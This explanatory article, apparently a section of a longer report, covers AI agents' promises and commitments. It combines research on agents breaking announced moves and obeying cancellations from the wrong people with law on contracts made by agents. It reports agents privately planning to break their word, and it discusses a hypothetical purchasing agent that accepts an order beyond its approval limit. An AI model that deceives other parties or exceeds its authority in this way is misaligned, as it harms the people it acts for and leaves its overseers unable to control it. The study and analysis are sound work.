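Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed one of these problems by letting models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, they wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made their actual move. The results depended on the game as much as on the model:

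| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but those two figures belong to Claude and Llama.

In the games where models broke their word most often, they had already planned to do so privately in more than 90% of cases. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where at least one player has to volunteer. When it broke its word in that game, it had rarely planned to, and had usually changed its mind after hearing what the other players announced.

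Agents can often break their announcements without cheating anyone. In the restaurant game, five Llama agents broke their word 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they gained almost $3 each. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and gained $2.

Mixing models caused more serious problems. Llama tended to act as if the others' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did not. One Llama agent among four Claude agents gained an average of $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent gained $2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not hurt each other this way, and by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish.

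It is debatable whether the models broke any commitments. Players gave up nothing by making announcements, the rules let them change their minds, and nobody accepted an offer. On the public account, a statement creates an obligation only if the norms in force give it that effect, and the prompts didn't specify whether they did. The experiments therefore show how models treat their own statements when nothing enforces them, not how often an agent would abandon an accepted order. The laptop agent might treat "We expect to deliver on 20 June" as a promise when A's agent means it only as a forecast, so the office should get the date into the order itself.

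### What to check before an agent writes "I will"

In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose that a promise written by a model should become a valid commitment only through a procedure that both sides have agreed on. The procedure specifies the debtor, the creditor, the conditions, the due date, the evidence of performance and the ways out. They illustrate the method with invented cases and have not yet tested whether it prevents bad promises.

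A purchasing agent could use a shorter list. Suppose it is about to write to D, "We will confirm our order by nine tomorrow."

| Check | What the agent needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Ability | It has a tool that can place the order with D |
| Authority | The finance manager has approved D, the total and the delivery date |
| Creditor | It knows which company, and which contact there, will receive the promise |
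| Record | The office has stored the promise where other staff and agents can find it |
| Mechanism | A scheduled job will start the agent before nine |

The creditor matters partly because the agent needs to know who could later release it from the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that this should depend on a person's standing in relation to the promise, not on rank. The record should also show which version of the terms the parties agreed to. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes records that include the parties, the outcome, a version number and the current state. Without the version number, the agent might find both $1,180 and $1,170 in its correspondence with D and confirm the wrong price.

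The agent should create the record and schedule the job before it sends the message to D. If it sends the message first and the scheduler then fails, D will have a promise but no job will be scheduled to carry it out.

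## Getting out of a commitment

Suppose supplier A did agree to $1,120 a laptop. The finance manager approved the order, the agent placed it, and A accepted. A now owes the office 40 laptops by 20 June, and the office owes A $44,800 if they arrive. If someone later says "forget about the laptops", the effect depends on who says it and to whom.

### Dropping, cancelling, releasing and revoking

| Event | Who does it | Example | Effect on what the office owes A |
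|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a goal | The debtor | The office decides that it no longer needs laptops | None |
| Cancellation | The debtor | The office tells A that it will not take the laptops | Violates the commitment, unless the contract lets the office leave |
| Release | The creditor | A tells the office that it need not go through with the purchase | Ends the commitment without a violation |
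| Revocation | The principal | The manager takes away the agent's right to place orders | None |

An office that has dropped its goal may still choose not to cancel. It might keep the order and resell the laptops, for example.

A release may also cover less than it seems to. Suppose A promised both laptops and carrying cases. Under Telang and colleagues' rules, releasing A from the laptops also ends the combined promise, because A cannot owe both items without owing the laptops. But A may still owe the cases. A message that releases a debtor should therefore list everything it covers.

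A revocation stops new orders but leaves existing ones in force. If it cancelled existing orders, the office could escape any bad bargain by revoking the authority of the agent that made it, and few suppliers would risk dealing with agents. Wang and colleagues include this principle in their proposed rules for testing agents, and extend it to actions whose outcome is still unknown. For example, if the agent sent its order a minute before the manager revoked its authority, somebody has to find out whether supplier A accepted.

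Somebody also has to look after the existing order, since the agent may no longer be allowed to pay A or arrange the delivery. The manager should withdraw any offers that suppliers haven't yet answered, because stopping the agent doesn't notify the suppliers.

### Who can release a debtor

The philosopher David Owens describes release from a promise as a power of the promisee, the person who receives the promise. He argues that people value promises partly because a promise gives them authority over what someone else does. For example, if an assistant promises Alice to book a room, Alice or a colleague she has named to decide for her can release it, but her manager can't do so just by being her manager.

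Singh also gives this power to the commitment's context, his term for the group whose rules govern it. The context settles disputes between debtor and creditor. If the office and A traded through an online marketplace, for instance, its operator might release every buyer who had ordered at a mistaken price. This makes promises somewhat less secure, so the marketplace should state in its rules when the operator may intervene. Singh also lets a creditor transfer its claim to somebody else. If A had sold a bank its claim to the $44,800, A could no longer release the office from paying.

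In the laptop order, the office can release A from delivering, and A can release the office from paying. If only the office releases A, A no longer has to deliver but still may, and if it does, the office has to pay. To undo the whole order by agreement, each side has to release the other.

### Testing whether agents know who can release them

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* reports an experiment set in a simulated company chat, where several colleagues share one assistant. One colleague asks it to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering 12 monitor arms when the supplier's quote arrives, and the assistant promises to do it. Later messages may cancel the request. An automatic notice then announces that the condition has been met.

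The experiment had fifteen situations:

| What happens after the promise | Situations | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | 1 | Carry out the promise |
| The requester cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it |
| A colleague named by the requester cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it and tell the requester |
| The requester's manager cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Carry it out, if the policy gives managers no say |
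| Another colleague cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Carry it out |
| A bot cancels | 1 | Carry it out |
| The manager or a colleague reports that the requester has cancelled | 2 | Ask the requester |
| The requester cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead after all | 1 | Drop it |
| A colleague claims, truly or falsely, that the task is impossible | 2 | Check the claim |

The researchers combined these with eight tasks in three wordings each, a short or long wait before the condition came true, and the presence or absence of a company policy. That makes 15 × 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,440 episodes. They tuned the prompts on two of the tasks and reported results on the other six, which account for 1,080 episodes. Under the policy, only the requester, or someone the requester had named, could cancel a request, and a manager could not do so by default. Without the policy, it isn't clear whether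 a manager can cancel, so the researchers left cancellations by the manager out of the scores for those episodes.

An assistant could wrongly drop a promise because someone with no right to cancel it said to, or wrongly carry one out after a valid release. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first error but always make the second. The researchers also had to allow for forgetting, since the models sometimes failed to carry out promises that nobody had cancelled. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

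| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped a promise on the wrong person's word | Carried out a released promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8%, 6% | 18%, 13% | 67%, 62% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8%, 6% | 19%, 5% | 53%, 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64%, 67% | 61%, 56% | 32%, 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31%, 25% | 64%, 21% | 4%, 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36%, 28% | 58%, 24% | 21%, 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17%, 17% | 28%, 1% | 0%, 0% |

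Llama dropped promises just as often when nobody had cancelled, so its 61% isn't evidence that it obeyed the wrong people. For Qwen3.8-27B, about half of the 64% remains after subtracting the rate at which it forgot promises nobody had cancelled. Some of what was counted as forgetting came from a fault in one task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement without giving it the text. GPT-6.1 Sol always asked for the text and never posted anything, but it forgot none of the other five tasks.

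Sol's 28% is an average over very different situations. When a colleague cancelled directly, Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs, mostly without asking anyone. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. When the colleague only hinted, Sol checked with the requester in 92% of runs. Both models seem to have followed the conversation well and then done what the last person told them.

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma more often made the opposite error. When the requester directly cancelled the promise, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted when the notice arrived a few turns later.

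Without the policy, five of the six models acted on a colleague's "go ahead after all" in 67 to 100% of runs, even though the requester had cancelled. Most acted immediately, without waiting for the original condition to be met. The sixth model, Sol, acted on the colleague's message in only 8% of runs.

### What the policy and a record repaired

With the policy, Sol almost stopped obeying the wrong people, and Qwen3.8-27B's rate of doing so fell below its rate of forgetting. The policy barely helped the models that carried out promises they had been released from, and Luna did this more often with the policy than without it.

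To find out what information the models lacked, the researchers followed every message with a note naming the promise and the person the assistant owed it to. Most models then obeyed the wrong people less often. But Gemma carried out released promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because the note still listed the promise as open after the requester had cancelled it. When the researchers also updated the promise's status in the note, Gemma's rate fell to 32%.

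In practice, nobody will keep a perfect record for the assistant. The researchers therefore had five of the models keep their own ledgers, leaving out Sol because it never carried out a promise it had been released from. If a named colleague cancelled or the task proved impossible, "fully correct" below also requires the assistant to tell the requester why it dropped the promise.

| Model | Carried out a released promise, no policy: without and with the ledger | Fully correct, with the policy: without and with the ledger |
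|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 6% | 44%, 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 4% | 59%, 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 24% | 35%, 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 0% | 63%, 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 0% | 49%, 83% |

Without the policy, the ledger made the models worse at rejecting invalid cancellations. They recorded these cancellations as releases in 42 to 85% of runs and then acted on those entries. The models needed the policy to identify valid cancellations and the ledger to keep track of them. Even with both, only Luna's improvement in full correctness was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

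Letting the two smaller models reason before answering had a similar effect to the ledger. Gemma carried out promises it had been released from in 9% of runs instead of 53%, but it obeyed the wrong people more often without the policy.

The setting was artificial. The researchers scripted every staff message and wrote the assistant's promise for it. Only the requester answered questions, so a model that sensibly asked another colleague got no reply. They ran most configurations only once. The rates may be quite different in a real office, but the difference between the two errors is large, and for the two models the researchers reran, it persisted when the wording changed. The laptop agent should therefore record who last changed the status of its order, and the office should give it a rule about who can change that status.

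### Paying a fee to leave

A creditor may refuse to release a debtor, so a buyer whose needs may change should negotiate a way out before it orders. In the 1990s, Sandholm and Lesser proposed *levelled-commitment contracts*, in which either side may leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The size of the penalty determines how binding the contract is, from zero, which lets either side leave at will, to an amount so large that neither ever would.

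The parties could instead list the events that excuse each of them from the commitment. But they may not foresee every event, and A cannot easily check whether the office's deadline has moved. A penalty avoids both problems because the side that leaves doesn't have to give a reason.

In a paper on workflow systems, Singh (1999) similarly lets agents cancel a commitment only if they satisfy the further commitments that then take effect, such as paying a fee. For the laptop order, with a fee of 5%, we could write:

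C(office, A, A accepts the order, the office pays $44,800 by 20 July if A delivers by 20 June, or cancels before A ships and pays $2,240)

An office that cancels in time and pays the fee now satisfies this commitment instead of violating it.

Such a contract can be better for both sides than a fully binding one. Suppose there is a 25% chance that D will cut its price to $1,050 before A ships. D's order would then cost $2,800 less than A's and arrive ten days earlier, making it worth $4,000 more to the office. A would have accepted as little as $43,600, so it expects to gain $1,200 from delivering. Suppose A would neither gain nor lose by keeping the laptops for another customer.

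| If D cuts its price | Office, compared with keeping A's order | A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fully binding contract | The same | $1,200 |
| The office pays the fee and leaves | $4,000 − $2,240 = $1,760 better | $2,240 |

Before anyone knows what D will do, the right to leave is worth $440 to the office (25% of $1,760) and $260 to A (25% of $1,040). Sandholm and Lesser showed more generally that levelled contracts can raise both sides' expected gains and can allow deals that one side would refuse if they were fully binding.

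If the fee were near $1,200, A's loss from cancellation, the office would leave only when it gained more than A lost. With a $500 fee, the office would leave for an offer only $600 better, and A would lose $700 more than the fee covered. With a $5,000 fee, the office would stay with A even if D's offer were $4,000 better.

Each side may also wait for the other to cancel first. Suppose A has found a customer who will pay more, while the office wants to switch to D. Whoever cancels pays the other $2,240, so both may go through with an order that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser took this into account and found that levelled contracts could still be better than fully binding ones.

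Full binding is safer when money can't make up for the loss. If A paid $2,240 to cancel the day before delivery, and no other supplier had 40 laptops in stock, the fee would be of little use to the office. A fee that rises as the delivery date approaches would give A a reason to cancel early, while the office could still order elsewhere.

### When the deadline moves after the order

Suppose A's contract includes the 5% cancellation fee, and the office then moves its deadline from 30 June to 15 June. Before the order, the office could have switched to D without owing A anything. Now the switch would cost:

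$47,200 for D's laptops + $2,240 for leaving A = $49,440

This is $1,440 over the $48,000 budget, so the agent has to go back to the finance manager. She, rather than the agent, should decide whether the budget covers only laptops, which would make the cancellation fee a separate expense. D's order needs her approval anyway.

| Option | Total cost | Delivery | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
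| Keep A's order | $44,800 | 20 June | The manager accepts that the laptops will be five days late |
| Pay A to deliver sooner | Up to $48,000 | 15 June | A agrees, and the manager approves the new total and date |
| Get a free release from A and buy from D | $47,200 | 10 June | A agrees, and the manager approves D |
| Pay A's fee and buy from D | $49,440 | 10 June | The manager approves D and another $1,440 |

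A might accept less than the full fee, but it will probably want at least the $1,200 it expects to gain from the order before giving it up. The budget leaves only $800 after paying for D, so even $1,200 would put the total $400 over. Paying A to deliver sooner may be the cheapest way to meet the deadline, since the office could offer up to $3,200 extra and stay within its budget.

The manager may also decide that the new deadline isn't worth the expense. Paying the fee and buying from D costs $4,640 more than keeping A's order, and the earlier delivery is worth only $1,200. To justify the switch, meeting the deadline would have to be worth at least another $3,440 to the office.

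While the manager decides, the agent can ask D to hold 40 laptops. It can also ask whether A could deliver by 15 June and what A would charge to release the office from the order. It should only ask, because saying "we are cancelling the order" could trigger the fee. If the agent cancelled and the manager then turned down D, the office would owe A $2,240 and have no laptops on the way.

If a salesperson at A replies "No problem, consider it cancelled", the agent should check that she has the authority to release the office from the order and that A will not charge the fee. It should get both in writing before it orders from D. Otherwise A may still deliver 40 laptops on 20 June and bill the office $44,800.

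## Who is legally bound when an artificial agent makes a contract

Suppose supplier A makes a firm offer of 40 laptops at $1,120 each, or $44,800 in all, with delivery on 20 June. The laptop agent isn't allowed to accept an offer that large without the finance manager's approval. It replies "Agreed" without asking her, and the ordering software doesn't stop it. Supplier A packs the laptops. The next day the manager, who has just arranged to lease 40 machines instead, finds out.

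The case raises three questions, each governed by different rules. The first is whether a contract exists even though nobody at the office read the offer. The second is whether the contract, if there is one, binds the office, whose agent had no permission to make it. The third is who bears the loss from an order that nobody wanted. The office might, for instance, owe A money and still recover it from the company that supplied the agent.

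### Whether there is a contract

In the United States, the main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. It is a model statute, so it has legal force only where a state has adopted it. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent. Two electronic agents can do so even if nobody was aware of their actions. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts section 14 in almost the same words.

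In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a similar text for countries to enact, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The Model Law explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which may respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. The Commissioners had simpler programs in mind when they drafted UETA, but they foresaw that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

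The legal scholar L. H. Scholz, however, cited in Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. If the manager had told the agent only to "sort out some laptops", it would be odd to say that she intended to pay $44,800 to A. The Commissioners answer that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under contract law, a message also usually has the meaning its recipient would reasonably give it. A saw a clear offer and a clear acceptance, and had no way of knowing how vague the manager's instructions were.

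These rules remove only the objection that no human was involved, and the parties must still meet the ordinary requirements for a contract. In the United States, for example, a sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed record. The Commissioners treat a purchase order that a computer issues in its owner's name as the owner's record and signature, so an e-mail that ends with the office's name may well meet this requirement. In our example, there is probably a contract if the word "Agreed" counts as the office's.

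### Whose contract it is

One answer is to treat the agent as a tool. The question of its authority then doesn't arise, just as it doesn't for an office printer that produces a signed order. Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the Commissioners explain that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. They add that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

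The Model Law leads to much the same answer. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. If that person's identity is unclear, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited from the action. An office that rents its agent from a software company would normally still be the user, since it wanted the laptops and set the limits.

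Attribution establishes only whose message it was. Both texts leave the message's legal effect to other law, which brings in the rules for human agents. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of authority:

- An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act.
- An agent has *apparent authority* if the other side reasonably believes that it may act, and this belief comes from something the principal has said or done.

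A human clerk with a $10,000 limit would have no actual authority to accept A's offer. She might still have apparent authority, for instance if the office had introduced her to A as its head of purchasing, or had paid for her earlier large orders without complaint. Her own assurance that she was allowed to sign would not be enough, because an agent can't acquire authority just by claiming it.

These rules are difficult to apply directly to software. A legal agent agrees to act for its principal, but a program isn't a legal person and can't agree. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A supplier also loses a remedy. A person who wrongly claims authority can be liable to the supplier who believed her, but the laptop agent has no money and A cannot sue it.

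A court could still borrow the test for apparent authority and ask what the office had led A to believe about its agent. An article on authority in agentic commerce, published on the legal website Mondaq, warns against confusing apparent authority with what the software permits. By contrast, A could see that the office had given the agent the office's e-mail address and let it negotiate with suppliers.

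The tool approach can bind the office where agency law would not. If a clerk exceeded her limit without apparent authority, the office would not normally be bound by the contract. If the agent is a tool, its message is the office's message even if the agent exceeded its instructions, so the office needs some other ground to escape the contract. This seems fair when A knew nothing of the limit, because the office could have enforced it and A could not. It is less fair if A knew that the agent needed approval and took the order anyway.

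### Disowning an unexpected order

Article 8 of the Model Law addresses this problem, though a country can adopt the rest of the law without it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, A may not rely on the agent's acceptance if the office could not reasonably have expected it and A knew, or should have known, that the office didn't expect it. This rule can produce different results from agency law.

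| What A had to go on | Agency law, applied to the agent | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The office had paid for earlier orders of this size | The contract probably binds the office | The contract binds the office, because A had no reason for doubt |
| The agent's own claim that it could place the order | The contract may not bind the office | The contract probably binds the office, for the same reason |
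| A notice from the office that orders above $10,000 need the manager's approval | The contract does not bind the office | The office escapes only if it could not reasonably have expected the agent to break its limit |

The case in the last row could become difficult for offices. Tests have repeatedly found language models exceeding their instructions, so A might argue that an office which wrote its limit only in a prompt should have expected the agent to exceed it. The office would still have other defences, since UNCITRAL did not mean to displace agency law or the law of mistake. It could also argue that "Agreed", from an agent known to need approval, can only mean "agreed, if the manager approves".

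A supplier may receive a notice that none of its employees has read. If A also uses an agent, the office's warning might sit only in that agent's inbox. Under section 15 of UETA, A has received a message once it enters the system A uses for such messages, even if nobody there is aware of it. A would then find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the warning.

UETA has no equivalent of article 8. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction. Suppose a salesperson at A types $1,120 as the total instead of the unit price, and the office's agent accepts at once without letting him correct it. He can avoid the contract if he promptly reports the error, follows the office's reasonable instructions for returning anything he has received, and hasn't benefited from it. If an agent makes the same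 mistake, its user doesn't have this protection and must generally rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which often depends on what the other side knew.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows how hard it can be to establish who is bound. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with very few orders. To close the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed funds, Quoine's software then bought Ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's founder had programmed that price as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

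The court held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because the exchange's own terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine had argued that the buyers traded by mistake and that B2C2 could not profit from this. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades while they were happening, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he neither realised that anyone who accepted the fallback price could do so only by mistake nor meant to exploit such a mistake. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

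The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic. B2C2's founder chose the fallback price, so it makes sense to ask why, but nobody chose $44,800 for the laptop agent. The model's developer had never heard of A, and whoever wrote the agent's prompt had told it not to accept such an offer. UNCITRAL considered a rule on a user's state of mind, based on the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. It left the rule out, so judges will have to work out the relevant factors case by case.

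The office would probably lose an argument from mistake in any event. A charged a normal price, $1,120 a laptop, and had no reason to suspect an error. The argument would be much stronger if the agent had accepted 400 laptops for $448,000 and A had known that the office had 40 employees.

### Blaming the agent

An agent's statements can cost its user money even without a contract. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after the journey, and Air Canada refused him the discount.

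In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation after a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave him wrong information. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

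The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a consumer who relied on a company for information about its own prices. A business supplier may find it harder to show that it reasonably relied on a chatbot. Still, if the laptop agent assures D that the finance manager will sign by noon, and D turns away another buyer, D could bring a similar claim even though it has no contract with the office.

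Some legislatures have ruled out Air Canada's kind of argument. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was someone else's. Utah's narrower rule, in force since 2024, stops a business from escaping certain consumer-protection laws by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

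Similarly, under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot excuse itself solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to include failing to perform a contract. None of these rules determines how to divide a loss between the developer and the user. If A sued both the office and the software company in California, neither could defend itself by blaming the agent, but each could still blame the other.

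### When a website refuses the agent

Suppose supplier A bans agents from its website, but the office sends its agent there with the manager's approval. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns this conflict between a user's permission and a site's refusal. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and its California equivalent. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as a human user to get past technical barriers.

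On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to an analysis on Mondaq, her ruling meant that a merchant's ban overrides a user's permission. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The question had never come before the court, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

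The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* sets out both sides' arguments. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in an address automatically. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

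The judges sided with Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes them as saying that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, they ruled this way partly because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's and because the statute refers to a person who gains access, not to a tool. The judges also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

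The ruling treats the agent as its user's tool, much as UETA does, but here this protects the developer. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it limited its decision to the facts before it. The result might differ for an agent that contacted a site directly from its developer's servers. Suppliers still don't have to serve agents, and can block them or rely on their terms of use. The case doesn't concern whether a purchase binds the user.

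Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but let the company pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

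### Who bears the loss once money has moved

If the contract binds the office and the office refuses the laptops, it may owe less than the full $44,800, because a seller who can resell the goods is normally entitled only to what it lost. If A finds another customer at $43,600, the office owes A about $1,200 plus any extra expenses. If the contract doesn't bind the office, A bears that loss.

Separate rules cover payment. In the US, they mainly divide losses between a customer and her bank or card issuer, and they depend on how she paid. A legal alert on agents' payments, published on Mondaq, summarises them as follows.

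| Payment | Rule | If the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The payment counts as authorised if she gave the agent her credentials, unless she had told the bank that the agent's authority was over |
| By consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but she may dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
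| By wire, or a business's payment order | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

A consumer whose agent buys the wrong laptop is usually better off if she paid by credit card. If she disputes the purchase successfully, the merchant generally bears the loss, and a merchant with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its card processing. The right to dispute charges also gives her a reason to claim that a purchase she merely regrets didn't arrive as agreed.

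The office has less protection if its agent also holds the credentials for its bank account and wires A the $44,800. If the bank checked those credentials in the way the office had agreed to, it may treat the payment as the office's, even though the manager never approved it. Article 4A also requires the bank to follow a customer's written instructions restricting the customer's payment orders. The office could have instructed the bank in writing to reject any transfer above $10,000 that the manager had not confirmed, which would have worked even if the agent ignored its own limit.

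The card networks have added their own rules. According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that let agents make payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. A company that complies can avoid the network's fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

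### What user, platform and merchant still dispute

The hardest cases are purchases that another article on Mondaq calls "misauthorized". There is no fraud or technical fault, the user delegated something, the agent was genuine and the merchant delivered, but the result isn't what the user meant. The authority article on Mondaq gives the example of an office worker who tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The usual brand is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending limit and follows the platform's substitution rule, but it is unclear whether she authorised it.

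Each party has a plausible argument. The user never agreed to that merchant or the delivery charge. The merchant received a valid order and filled it. The platform's agent stayed within the settings she had chosen. US payments law doesn't settle the dispute between her and the platform, so the outcome depends on their contract and on what each can prove. Unlike most small merchants, large ones can often make the platform accept the risk by contract.

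Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids much of this by asking the user to approve every purchase. She doubts that this requirement will last, and wants the industry to settle in advance who pays for an agent's bad judgement. It could, for example, choose the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

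In our example, that party is probably the office. It could have set its ordering system to reject large orders without an approval, whereas A would have had to telephone every customer to check. The answer changes if the office had set such a limit and the software company's update disabled it, or if A had read the office's notice and ignored it. Applying the test may therefore require as much evidence as an ordinary lawsuit, unless the parties turn it into simple rules beforehand.

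They can do this by contract. For example, an office and a supplier could agree that no order above $10,000 counts unless it carries a code that only the finance manager can issue. Articles 7 and 8 of the Model Law give priority to such agreements. The European Law Institute is preparing standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The May 2026 version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. However, the lawyers cited by PYMNTS point out that a contract between a vendor and a business doesn't bind consumers or regulators.

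Vendors may also face claims from people they have no contract with. A US court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers. Workday can legally be an agent because it is a company, even though its software can't.

### Records that prove what the agent was allowed to do

Under section 9 of UETA, a party to such a dispute can prove in any manner that a message was someone's act, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Nobody denies that the office's agent wrote "Agreed", so identifying the sender isn't enough here. The office also has to show what the agent was allowed to do and what A knew about it.

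| What the office may have to prove | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| The agent's limits on the day | The version of its mandate then in force, including how much discretion it had |
| Whether the manager approved the order | An approval that names the supplier, total and delivery date, with the time she gave it |
| Whether anyone had withdrawn the agent's authority | The time of the withdrawal, and any notices to the bank and suppliers |
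| What A knew about the limits | Notices to A, the trading agreement and the history of earlier orders |
| What the two sides agreed | The offer and reply as each side sent and received them, with the terms that applied |
| How the agent came to accept | Its instructions, the data it saw, its tool calls and the version of the model |

The copies from both sides matter because, under section 15 of UETA, an automatic receipt shows that a message arrived, but not that the text A received matches the text the agent sent. The office should also keep its approvals where the agent cannot edit them. Otherwise, A could suggest that someone altered them after the dispute began.

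Wagman observes that a signed mandate can't show that the agent interpreted the manager's wishes correctly or acted in her interest. The agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence, since a model may settle on an action well before it writes that it has chosen. A record of what the agent read and which functions it called is more useful. If the log records that the approval system returned "no approval found" just before the agent wrote "Agreed", the office can prove that the agent exceeded its authority. The same entry would also help A by showing that the office's software detected the problem and sent the acceptance anyway.

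If the office rents the agent, the software company may keep this log and treat it as confidential. UNCITRAL acknowledged this difficulty when it decided against a general duty to disclose such records. The office should secure access to the log in its contract with the company before the agent places its first order.

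## Whether an artificial agent can itself be responsible

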